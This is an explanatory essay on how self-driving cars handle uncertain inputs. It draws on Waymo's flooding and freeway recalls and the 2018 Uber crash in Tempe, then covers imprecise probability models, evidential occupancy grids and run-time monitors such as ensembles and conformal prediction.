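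Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. On a road with a 40 mph speed limit, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. Waymo identified the defect as a tendency on faster roads to "slow but not stop" in response to such water.

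Waymo left the cause field blank and did not mention depth, so any explanation of the car's decision is partly inference. The car had evidently detected the water and treated it as a possible hazard. To choose between crossing and stopping, it also needed estimates of the water's depth and speed. Cameras and lidar can show where the surface is, but muddy water can hide the road beneath it.

Slowing makes sense for shallow water, because tyres grip better at lower speed. In deep water, it only means the car takes longer to get into trouble. Slowing also gives the sensors more time to identify a shape in the road, but it may not help them judge the water's depth, which may be no clearer from 5 m than from 40 m. In that case, the car has to stop before the water or accept the chance that it is too deep.

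A car can also make the opposite mistake. FOX 7 Austin reports that in early May a Waymo car blocked traffic in Austin, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. The water may have been very different in the two incidents, but in both the right action depended on its depth.

On the day of the flood, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. This interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was more likely. It did not give the cars a way to measure water depth. It can work without one, but it relies on predicting where floods will occur. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall (2026) described the full remedy as still under development. The Los Angeles Times also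 reported that Waymo was working on additional software safeguards (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026).

A car can also infer tyre grip from how its wheels respond, but it learns little this way about the road ahead. If the planner assumes that the car can brake at 0.9 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, it will expect to stop from 20 m/s in about 23 m. On a slippery road that allows only 0.4 g, the car would need about 51 m. A collision probability based on the shorter distance would leave out every obstacle in the other 28 m.

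### When a sensor fails

Sensor failure is easier to notice than missing depth, because a working sensor should produce data steadily. If one sensor fails, the others may still supply a position, but with a larger error. The dilution problem then affects the planner again.

Another option is to give control to a person. Uber's 2018 test system did this, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A sensor error or system fault could suddenly disengage the automated driving system, with an audible alert to the operator in the driver's seat. When the system could anticipate a disengagement, for example at the edge of the mapped area, it warned the operator earlier and began to slow the car if they did not respond.

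A human operator needs time to react. On the trip that ended in the Tempe crash, the operator took control three seconds after an earlier disengagement alert. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 60 m in that time. A driverless car has no operator to alert, so it needs a default action that it can carry out with its remaining sensors.

### Unrecognised objects and lost tracks

A car can have working sensors and a clear view, yet fail to recognise what it sees. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026), Waymo told NHTSA that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The possible causes were that the software failed to recognise the zone or that it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the first case, the planner would treat the road as an ordinary freeway unless a separate check detected that the scene was unfamiliar.

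The problem continued after that filing. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported in November that Waymo had issued another recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The company had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

The best-documented case of failed recognition is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an automated driving system and a human operator. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away.

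Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", the class for unknown objects. It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would stay in that lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary.

When the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so each time it reclassified the woman, it lost the evidence of how she had been moving. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's data.

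| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the left lane |
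| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar estimated a speed when it first detected the woman. At 5.2 seconds, the software treated the lidar detection as a new object and could not determine its velocity. The evidence did not support any prediction, but the software predicted that the object would stay where it was, which was wrong.

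At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 m/s, a person can cover about 7 m in 5.2 seconds, enough to cross roughly two lanes, so the software had no good reason to exclude her from the car's path. If it had recorded her speed as unknown instead of exactly zero, the planner could have accounted for the possibility that she would walk into that path.

The later prediction was wrong in a different way. When the software kept the same label long enough to build up a history, it predicted she would travel along the left lane because that was the usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle there, but she was walking across the lanes. The prediction switched between two paths, and both kept her away from the car until 1.5 seconds before impact. The car reported no sensor or system failure because every step had produced an output in the expected form.

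The car had time to stop. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts it about 48 m from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision. It needed about 42 m to stop within the software's braking limits. A correct prediction at that moment would have left a small margin, and an earlier one would have left much more.

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds, it predicted that the "bicycle" would be fully in the car's path, and the steering plan no longer worked. The software did not classify the situation as an emergency until then. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking beyond the system's normal limits, which were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a rate of change in deceleration of 5 m/s³.

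The software then suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. In that time, the system could check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

By the same rough calculation, the car was about 22 m from impact when the delay began and travelled about 19 m before it ended. By then, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake at maximum force just to make a collision less severe. Instead, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator started steering 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

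A delay to check for false alarms does less harm when the software recognises danger early. In Tempe, the software had wrongly predicted for four seconds that there was no conflict, so the delay used up most of the remaining distance.

Software was only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It also cited Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and insufficient state oversight. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving.

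After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. This supplies much of the missing information, because a person's last few positions show roughly how fast and in what direction they are moving, however the software classifies them. It does not help with an object that has only just appeared, or one that the sensors can no longer detect, such as the pedestrian beneath a Cruise car in San Francisco in 2023.

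### Unclear intentions

Keeping the track would have shown that the woman was moving across the road, but a track cannot always show what someone will do next. A pedestrian standing at the kerb may be about to cross or may be waiting for a friend. In both cases the sensors can measure her position and speed accurately, but the car still lacks an estimate of the chance that she will step out.

A learned predictor fills this gap with weights from its training data. Uber's system relied more crudely on observed movement, because it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only if it kept detecting them and classifying them as pedestrians. It had little basis for predicting whether a person standing still at the kerb would cross.

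Other drivers' attention is just as difficult to measure. McGill and colleagues assumed that a hidden or visible car would cause an incident if it was within its comfortable stopping distance. Beyond that distance, they assumed the chance fell exponentially, at a rate set by an "attention" parameter they chose. For model cars they used 0.5 per metre, which gives a chance of about 14% at 4 m beyond the stopping distance. A value of 0.1 would give 67%. The result therefore depends on a parameter that the car does not measure for the driver approaching it.

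Yu and colleagues more cautiously treated the speed and route of visible vehicles as unknown. They spread imaginary points for each vehicle along its possible lanes, as they did on hidden road. This keeps the planner from relying on a poor guess about intention, but it also discards speed measurements that may be good, so the car may slow for a vehicle that has almost stopped. They noted that a good tracker could let the planner drive less conservatively.

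### When the calculation is late

Even with all the inputs it needs, a car may not finish the calculation in time. Designers can save time by doing some of the work in advance. Wang and colleagues simulated pedestrian crossings before the drive and stored the safety values in a table. The car can look up a value quickly, but the table covers only the road layout and pedestrian behaviour in the simulations. Jia and colleagues instead trained a network that took an average of 6.67 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics processor. That leaves plenty of time in a 100-millisecond cycle, although a car's computer must also run its other software and handle the slowest cases.

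If a new result does not arrive, the simplest substitute is the previous plan. Its collision probability may have been correct when the software calculated it, but other road users have moved since then. Each result needs a timestamp so that the planner does not treat an old probability as current.

The Tempe data show how quickly a plan can become impossible to carry out, although a late calculation did not cause that crash. The plan to steer around the woman was valid 1.5 seconds before impact and impossible 0.3 seconds later, which is three planning cycles in a car that replans ten times a second.

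## A known range compared with ignorance

A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose a fleet's map divides the road into small patches and stores the probability that a passing car will find each one occupied. On 200 earlier passes, the fleet's cars found one patch, beside a loading bay, occupied 100 times. No car has observed a second patch, which is behind a wall. The software may store 0.5 for both patches, the first because it was occupied on half the passes and the second because the programmer chose 0.5 as the starting value.

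*Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) uses that starting value when it combines the views of several connected vehicles in an occupancy grid. The grid divides the surrounding area into cells and records how likely each one is to be occupied. Every cell starts each time step at 0.5, and a vehicle that cannot see a cell leaves its value unchanged. A cell that no vehicle can see therefore ends the step at 0.5, as does a cell where one vehicle detects an obstacle and an equally reliable one detects free road.

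The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the balance of evidence (how far it favours one answer over another) from its weight (how much of it there is). The evidence about the two patches has the same balance but very different weight, and a single number can express only the balance.

### Sets of probabilities

One remedy is to store every probability that the evidence allows. The encyclopedia compares such a set to a committee in which each member has one exact opinion. The lowest and highest opinions set the limits of the range. The limits for an event also determine the limits for its opposite, so if the collision probability lies between 0 and 0.002, the probability of no collision lies between 0.998 and 1.

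A probability can be uncertain within a range even when every input is exact. Suppose the road ahead is slippery with probability 0.2 and a pedestrian steps out with probability 0.1. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is 0.02. If nothing is known about how they are related, the chance could be anywhere from 0 (pedestrians never step out when the road is slippery) to 0.1 (they step out only when it is slippery). A planner that multiplies the two probabilities assumes the events are independent, even if no one has checked.

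For counted cases, the statistician Peter Walley proposed a simple way to set the limits in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996). If an event occurred in *n* of *N* comparable cases, his imprecise Dirichlet model gives the probability that it will occur in the next one as

lower limit = n / (N + s)

upper limit = (n + s) / (N + s)

The designer chooses the constant *s*, a positive number, in advance. The model starts from a set of priors, which are distributions for the long-run share of cases in which the event occurs. Each prior has the same weight as *s* imaginary cases. The lower limit comes from assuming that the event occurred in none of the imaginary cases, and the upper limit from assuming that it occurred in all of them.

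With *s* = 2, the patch by the loading bay gets a range of 100/202 to 102/202, or 0.495 to 0.505. The patch behind the wall gets 0/2 to 2/2, or 0 to 1. If a car has had 1,000 comparable encounters without a collision, the probability of a collision in the next one is between 0 and 2/1,002, or about 0.002. In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) contrasts this with the usual Bayesian method, which starts from one symmetric prior. That method gives the same prediction for the next case after 100 observations of each kind as it does after none.

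The narrow range for the loading bay limits the probability that the patch is occupied on the next pass, not the long-run share of passes on which it is occupied. After 200 passes, that share is still fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.57. For the same reason, the upper limit of 0.002 is lower than the 95% bound of about 0.003 for 1,000 collision-free samples.

### Which encounters are comparable?

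The formula requires cases that are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the same results is equally probable. In practice, the cases are not exchangeable if shuffling the records would lose useful information, as it would if the safe encounters all came before a software update that changed how the car brakes.

Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 encounters took place at night in the rain, and the car is now driving at night in the rain. If the designer counts only those 10, the range becomes 0 to 2/12, or about 0.17. If there is also a cyclist without lights, and the records contain no such encounter, the range is 0 to 1. The model has no rule for how closely the counted encounters should match the present case. A broad group gives a narrow range that may not apply to the present case, but matching more closely may leave too few encounters to give a useful range.

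The width of a range also doesn't show whether the evidence conflicts. For the unidentified shape in the road, the two groupings of earlier cases gave 1% and 30%. With 1,000 cases in each group, the model gives two narrow ranges that are far apart, about 1.0% to 1.2% and 29.9% to 30.1%.

### Belief, plausibility and the unknown cell

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another notation, in which software assigns part of the evidence to "unknown". Each cell in an occupancy grid has one mass for occupied, one for free and one for unknown, and the three add up to 1. The belief that the cell is occupied equals the occupied mass, and it is the lower limit on the probability that the cell is occupied. The upper limit is the plausibility, which adds the unknown mass because that part could be either occupied or free.

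Suppose a sensor reading of "occupied" assigns a mass of 0.6 to occupied and leaves 0.4 unknown, and a reading of "free" does the same for free. Dempster's rule combines two readings by multiplying their masses. The product of "occupied" and "free", 0.36 here, represents a contradiction, so the rule discards it and divides the remaining products by 0.64 so they add up to 1. The table gives the results, and its last column splits the unknown mass equally between occupied and free, as software commonly does when it needs a single number.

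| Readings of the cell | Occupied | Free | Unknown | Belief to plausibility | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| One "occupied", one "free" | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Two of each | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.087 | 0.457 to 0.543 | 0.5 |

The mass assigned to "unknown" allows belief in "occupied" and belief in "free" to both be low, as the critics of false confidence wanted. Martin adds that the method must also limit how often it assigns high belief to a false claim.

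A grid that stores these masses is called an evidential occupancy grid. *Inverse RL Scene Dynamics Learning for Nonlinear Predictive Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a driving system that builds one from lidar and radar data using Dempster-Shafer theory. Free cells appear in green, occupied cells in red and unknown cells in black, and the strength of the colour shows the degree of occupancy. Under the paper's assumption that the drivable area coincides with free space, an unknown cell does not count as drivable merely because the sensors have detected nothing in it.

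The extra mass does not necessarily produce a better map. Berlenko and Krinkin (2026), in *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, compared evidential grids with ordinary Bayesian ones. In their first simulation with several robots, the evidential grid drew boundaries between occupied and free cells 12% more sharply. But the two methods had drawn conclusions of different strength from each reading. When Berlenko and Krinkin matched the single probability that each method derived from one reading, the evidential grid's boundaries were 22% less sharp than the Bayesian grid's. A different way of matching slightly favoured the evidential grid in a simulation with one robot. When they gave a route planner 500 pairs of start and end points, it found a route for 99.8% of them with either map.

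These results come from simulations and indoor robots. Berlenko and Krinkin converted the masses to single probabilities before scoring the maps, and scored accuracy only in cells with at least three test readings. They did not test the most important question here, which is whether a planner does better when it can tell an unseen cell from one where the evidence is evenly balanced.

They did prove that, under Dempster's rule, every informative reading reduces the unknown mass, even when it contradicts the earlier ones. With the masses used above, five "free" readings in a row leave only 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, as unknown. If a van then blocks the view, a pedestrian could walk into the cell while the grid still shows it as 99% free. To prevent this, the software has to move mass back to "unknown" as the readings get older.

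### When more evidence does not narrow the range

A car that starts from complete ignorance may be unable to learn from its sensors. Suppose it gets a radar return that is nine times as likely from a solid object as from steam. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds that the shape is solid by nine, so a starting probability of 0.5 becomes 0.9, and 0.01 becomes about 0.08. But probabilities of 0 and 1 don't change. If the car's set of starting probabilities contains every value from 0 to 1, the updated set does too, however many returns the car gets. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats it as a known problem for the view that the set should include everything compatible with the evidence.

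The imprecise Dirichlet model also starts with limits of 0 and 1, but observations can narrow them because none of its priors counts for more than *s* cases. With *s* = 2, one occupied pass moves the limits for the patch behind the wall to 1/3 and 1. Bernard notes that observations have no effect as *s* approaches infinity, and that one occupied pass makes the next one certain as *s* approaches zero.

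The limits are therefore estimates too. After 1,000 encounters without a collision, the upper limit is 0.001 if *s* is 1, 0.002 if *s* is 2 and 0.01 if *s* is 10. With the same records, a planner that rejects any path with an upper limit above 0.0015 would accept the path if *s* is 1 and reject it if *s* is 2.

Sensor errors cause a more serious problem. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, extended the model to observations that may be wrong. If every kind of case has any chance, however small, of being recorded as any other kind, the limits on the probability stay at 0 and 1 no matter how much data is collected.

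In one of their examples, an observer records 12 objects of one type and 23 of another, with a 20% chance of mistaking either type for the other. For nearly every prior in the set, the probability that the next object is of the first type is about 0.34. It rises to 1 only for priors that give almost all their probability to every object being of the first type, which would mean that all 23 observations of the second type were mistakes.

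Any count based on raw detections has this problem, because detectors make mistakes. Collision counts can avoid it if a real collision can never go unrecorded. Each safe record must then be correct, so the theorem of Piatti and colleagues implies that the upper limit after 1,000 safe encounters remains 0.002.

The practical remedy is to exclude extreme priors, for example by limiting the starting probability that the shape is solid to between 0.01 and 0.99. After three independent radar returns like the first, the range is about 0.88 to 1, which is narrow enough to act on. But the designer has to justify the 0.01, because if the right figure for that street is one in 100,000, the shape is probably steam even after those returns. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs, but a designer still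 has to decide which starting beliefs to allow.

New evidence can even widen a range, an effect known as dilation (unrelated to the probability dilution of noisy position data). Suppose half of all drivers at a junction yield, and every driver signals their intention by either flashing their headlights or not flashing them. The car has no information about which signal means "I will yield". Before it sees a signal, the probability that the driver yields is 0.5. If the driver flashes, that probability becomes the chance that flashing means yielding, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is just as wide if the driver doesn't flash. Some philosophers take this as a sign that sets of probabilities are a faulty model of belief. Others reply that the car has learned something it cannot interpret. In either case, a designer can't use the width of the range as a simple measure of how much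 evidence there is.

### Does a probability always exist?

The economist John Maynard Keynes held in 1921 that nobody can give a numerical value to the probability of every argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts. Orthodox Bayesians disagree. They hold that a coherent agent always has a probability, because a probability is a willingness to bet at certain odds, and every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet. Suppose a collision is 100 times as bad as stopping. Driving on then has the lower expected loss only if the collision probability is below 0.01, so a car that drives on acts as if the probability were below 0.01, whatever its software stores.

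Critics answer that a choice does not fully reveal the belief behind it. If one of two options improves slightly, someone who was indifferent between them will choose it, but someone who was undecided may remain undecided. The car has to act, but that does not show that the evidence determined the probability its action implies.

A Bayesian designer with no evidence still has to choose a prior probability. The traditional choice is a uniform prior, which gives every possibility the same probability, but the result depends on how the designer divides up the possibilities. If the possibilities for a hidden cell are "occupied" and "free", the probability that it is occupied is 1/2. If they are "vehicle", "pedestrian", "debris" and "free", that probability is 3/4. Walley built his model partly to avoid this problem, and its limits on the probability that the cell is occupied are 0 and 1 under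 both descriptions.

The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Suppose a hidden vehicle is 40 m from a junction and moving at between 5 and 20 m/s, so it will arrive in 2 to 8 seconds. The chance that it arrives within 4 seconds, which requires a speed above 10 m/s, is 2/3 if all speeds are equally likely but 1/3 if all arrival times are equally likely. Yu and colleagues spread their imaginary vehicles evenly over speed. Spreading them evenly over arrival time would have been just as neutral, but would have given the planner a different penalty.

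The best-known challenge to the Bayesian view comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue. In the second, yellow wins either way, so the choice implies that blue is more probable than red, and no single set of probabilities fits both choices.

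A range of probabilities does fit people's choices. The probability of red is exactly 1/3, while the probability of blue lies between 0 and 2/3. "Blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3, while "red or yellow" lies between 1/3 and 1. In both choices, people prefer the bet with the known probability.

The Bayesian answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is that people are applying a habit that makes sense elsewhere. Someone who offers a bet may have rigged it, so it is sensible to suspect the colour whose number is hidden. This explains the choices using ordinary probabilities. If it is right, people's reactions to the urn are a poor guide for a car, since nobody arranges the traffic behind a wall to win a bet. Some experiments also suggest that the pattern is less common than researchers had thought. But how people choose does not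 settle how a car should choose, and the car has little evidence about the hidden patch in either case.

Adam Elga attacked sets of probabilities more directly. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and somebody offers an agent two bets in turn. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But if the probability of heads could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −10 to 15, so the agent may refuse both. Elga argued that no decision rule for such sets could forbid this. He later acknowledged that one kind of rule does, although its critics say it gives odd results in other cases.

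Bayesians can also represent the difference between the two patches of road without a range. If both start from a uniform prior, one new occupied pass moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.67 for the patch behind the wall, but only from 0.5 to 0.502 for the loading bay. To calculate this, the software has to store a count as well as a probability. One version of the Bayesian grid that Berlenko and Krinkin tested did so. The fleet's operator would then have good reason to collect more records of the hidden patch but little reason to collect more of the loading bay. But if a car had to pass either patch today without seeing it, an ordinary Bayesian planner would still use 0.5, while a planner that uses the limits could slow down for the hidden patch alone.

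## How the car can tell that its estimate is unreliable

A fleet can count how often its cars found a patch of road occupied, but a learned predictor provides no such count with its output. It outputs a probability in the usual form even when a scene is unlike any in its training data. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, which checks while the car drives whether the planner can rely on another component's output. The monitor computes a score from its input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

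| Monitor | Input | Score | Basis of the threshold | Assumption that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | One scene, given to several models | Spread of their outputs | Spread in familiar scenes | Models that are wrong disagree with each other |
| Distance from the training data | A network's internal description of the scene | Distance to the nearest training scenes | Distances for familiar scenes kept out of training | Scenes that cause errors are far from the training scenes |
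| Sensor consistency | Estimates from two sensors | Gap between them, relative to their usual error | Largest gap that ordinary error explains | The sensors do not share a fault |
| Conformal prediction | A prediction, and the errors of past predictions | Size of the region that covers most past errors | Largest region the planner can use | The present case resembles the past ones |

### Disagreement within an ensemble

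An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points, and often on different samples of the data. Training brings the models' estimates close together where data are plentiful, but elsewhere the models extrapolate in different ways. Suppose five models estimate the chance that a driver will yield. If their estimates are 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the remaining uncertainty is probably aleatory. Estimates of 0.20, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95 have the same average, but that average depends heavily on which models the designer trained.

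Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, used an ensemble of ten neural networks to drive a simulated truck on a three-lane highway. Each network estimated the value, or expected future reward, of each possible action, such as changing lane or braking. An action's uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. The score settled at about 0.01 in familiar traffic, so Hoel and colleagues set 0.02 as the limit for a reliable estimate. The truck took the action with the highest average value among those that scored below the limit. If none did, it braked at 4 m/s².

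Hoel and colleagues paired each network with a second network whose random settings never changed, so that the estimates would differ outside the training data. The second network added an arbitrary amount to every estimate. During training, the first network learned to cancel that amount in situations that came up often. In other situations the amount remained, and it differed from pair to pair.

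All the cars in training were moving, but in one test the researchers placed a stationary vehicle 300 m ahead of the truck, which was travelling at 25 m/s, with slower cars blocking the next lane. A single network trained on the same traffic braked too late and hit the vehicle. While the vehicle was still far away, the ensemble also gave the highest value to keeping its speed, which would have led to a collision. But as soon as the vehicle came within the 200 m sensor range, the ensemble's disagreement passed the threshold and the truck braked hard. It needed about 78 m to stop at that rate, so it had plenty of room.

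A second test had a narrower margin. A car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 m/s, far faster than any in training. The networks gave the highest value to pulling out in front of it, but that action's score was just above 0.025, which exceeded the threshold. Staying in lane and braking gently scored about 0.015, so the truck did this until the car had passed. With a threshold of 0.03, the truck might have pulled out. Hoel and colleagues switched the threshold off when they tested the truck in familiar traffic, so these tests don't show how often it would have braked unnecessarily.

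Their follow-up, *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021), showed a drawback of a strict threshold. A truck learned to cross a junction where other vehicles drove at up to 15 m/s, and then faced vehicles at up to 25 m/s. Without a threshold, collisions increased with traffic speed. A strict threshold cut collisions to almost zero, but the truck more often failed to cross before the simulation timed out.

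The follow-up also scored the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The aleatory score came from the spread of outcomes that each network estimated, and the epistemic score came from the disagreement between the networks' averages. In dense but familiar traffic, limits on both scores reduced the collision rate from 0.9% to 0.0% but raised the average crossing time from 32.0 to 48.9 seconds. The aleatory limit caused nearly all of the delay.

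### Planning across an ensemble

An ensemble can also help to choose the path. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several models on expert driving in one simulated town. Each model rated how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. The cautious version of their planner judged each path by its lowest rating, and another version used the average. The table shows the share of runs that reached their destination without an infraction on kinds of road that the training did not include.

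| Planner | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, average rating | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest rating | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The ensemble helped on all three kinds of road, but even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout runs.

Filos and colleagues then tested whether the ensemble could at least warn of a crash. They collected 50 crashes for each method and measured the uncertainty four seconds before each one. The variance between the models' ratings gave useful warning, but a single model's rating of its own plan did not. They used separate data to set the warning threshold so that the monitor would miss only a chosen share of crashes. This controls the rate of missed crashes but not the rate of false alarms.

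A designer can also sample many versions of one network instead of training several. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, measured the share of sampled versions that agreed with the chosen steering angle. Below 0.7 the car slowed and alerted its operator, and below 0.6 it braked and asked the operator to take over. The share of simulated runs that stayed safe rose from 0 to 0.90 when the car drove towards an obstacle in unfamiliar conditions. In the familiar version of the scene, the car never stopped needlessly. The drawback is computing time, because estimating the share of versions that agree to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 samples for every decision, by their formula.

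### Distance from the training data

Engineers call a scene out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data used to train a model. A monitor can test for this. Before a network produces its output, it converts the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The monitor measures the distance from the present scene's embedding to the nearest embeddings of training scenes, and flags the scene if that distance exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers can run the monitor on familiar scenes that they kept out of training and choose a distance that only one in 1,000 of them exceeds. This sets the false-alarm rate for familiar scenes, but it doesn't determine what share of unfamiliar scenes the monitor will catch.

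The distance is useful only if it tracks the predictor's errors. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a simple predictor, which assumes that each vehicle keeps its current velocity, on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. The cities look different and their traffic keeps to opposite sides of the road, yet the predictor's 90th-percentile error was about 24 m in both. Moving from straight driving to turning, which can happen on a single street, caused a large enough change that the researchers had to correct for it. A monitor that measured visual distance from Boston could therefore raise false alarms throughout Singapore and miss the turns. A learned predictor that had picked up Boston's traffic habits might do worse in Singapore, so the right measure of distance depends on the predictor.

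An embedding can also leave out the feature that makes an object unfamiliar, because training preserves only what the network needs for its task. A network trained to distinguish vehicles from pedestrians might give a horse-drawn cart almost the same embedding as a van. The monitor would then classify the cart as familiar, although it moves and brakes differently from a van.

### Consistency between sensors

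Two sensors that measure the same thing should roughly agree. Suppose the lidar places an object 40 m ahead with a standard error of 0.6 m, and the camera places it at 44 m with a standard error of 0.8 m. If the errors are independent, the score is the gap divided by the combined standard error:

z = |y₁ − y₂| / √(S₁² + S₂²) = 4 / 1 = 4

If the errors follow a bell curve, a score above 3.3 occurs by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons, so the monitor would raise an alarm at that threshold.

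A larger standard error makes a problem harder for this check to detect, as happens with probability dilution. If the camera's standard error were 8 m, the same gap would score only 0.5 and look normal.

Sensors can also agree because they have the same gap, such as a pedestrian behind a van or the depth of floodwater.

A monitor can also compare a system's outputs over time. In Tempe, for example, a monitor that counted how often Uber's software reclassified the woman with the bicycle could have raised an alarm while the car still had room to stop.

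Newer driving models that write out their reasoning allow another kind of consistency check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether the written reasoning matches the planned path. For example, the monitor could flag a plan to keep going after the driving model has written that it will yield. It could not detect an error that appears in both, such as when the driving model fails to detect a cyclist and neither its reasoning nor its path accounts for the cyclist.

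### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to decide how large a region to draw around a prediction. Suppose a predictor has forecast the positions of 99 cyclists two seconds ahead, and the operator knows where each one ended up. To build a region with 95% coverage:

1. Measure the distance between each forecast and the cyclist's real position.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
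3. Take the error at rank (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. Suppose it is 2.1 m.
4. Draw a circle with a radius of 2.1 m around the next forecast.

If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest and falling inside the circle. This holds for any predictor and any error distribution. With *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the error that sets the size of the region has rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With fewer than 19 cases, the rank for 95% coverage exceeds the number of cases, and the region is unbounded.

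The result is a region rather than a collision probability, but the car can use it with the overlap rule from satellite tracking, in which the operator acts if an object's region touches the collision zone. A monitor can also raise an alarm when the region is too wide for the planner to use.

The uncertainty a model reports often doesn't match the size of its errors, so this calibration can help even when a model already reports one. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that conformal prediction brought coverage on highway traffic close to the 95% target, both for an ensemble and for a network with randomly disabled parts.

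The 95% is an average over all cases. If nine cases in ten occur by day, the method could cover 97% of daytime cases and only 77% of night-time ones and still average 95%. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each scene from a limited amount of data.

Coverage can also fall when conditions change, because past and present cases are no longer exchangeable. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a robust version that allows for some change, but the designer has to decide how much. The car itself may cause the change. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) points out that a planner that uses the regions will drive differently, so other road users will react differently and the old errors may no longer apply. It alternates between driving and recalibrating until the regions stop changing.

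### Language models as monitors

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, could detect hazards that a geometric check misses. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models in a driving simulator. Each model received a front-camera image with the planned path drawn on it and classified the path as safe or unsafe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds caused a collision.

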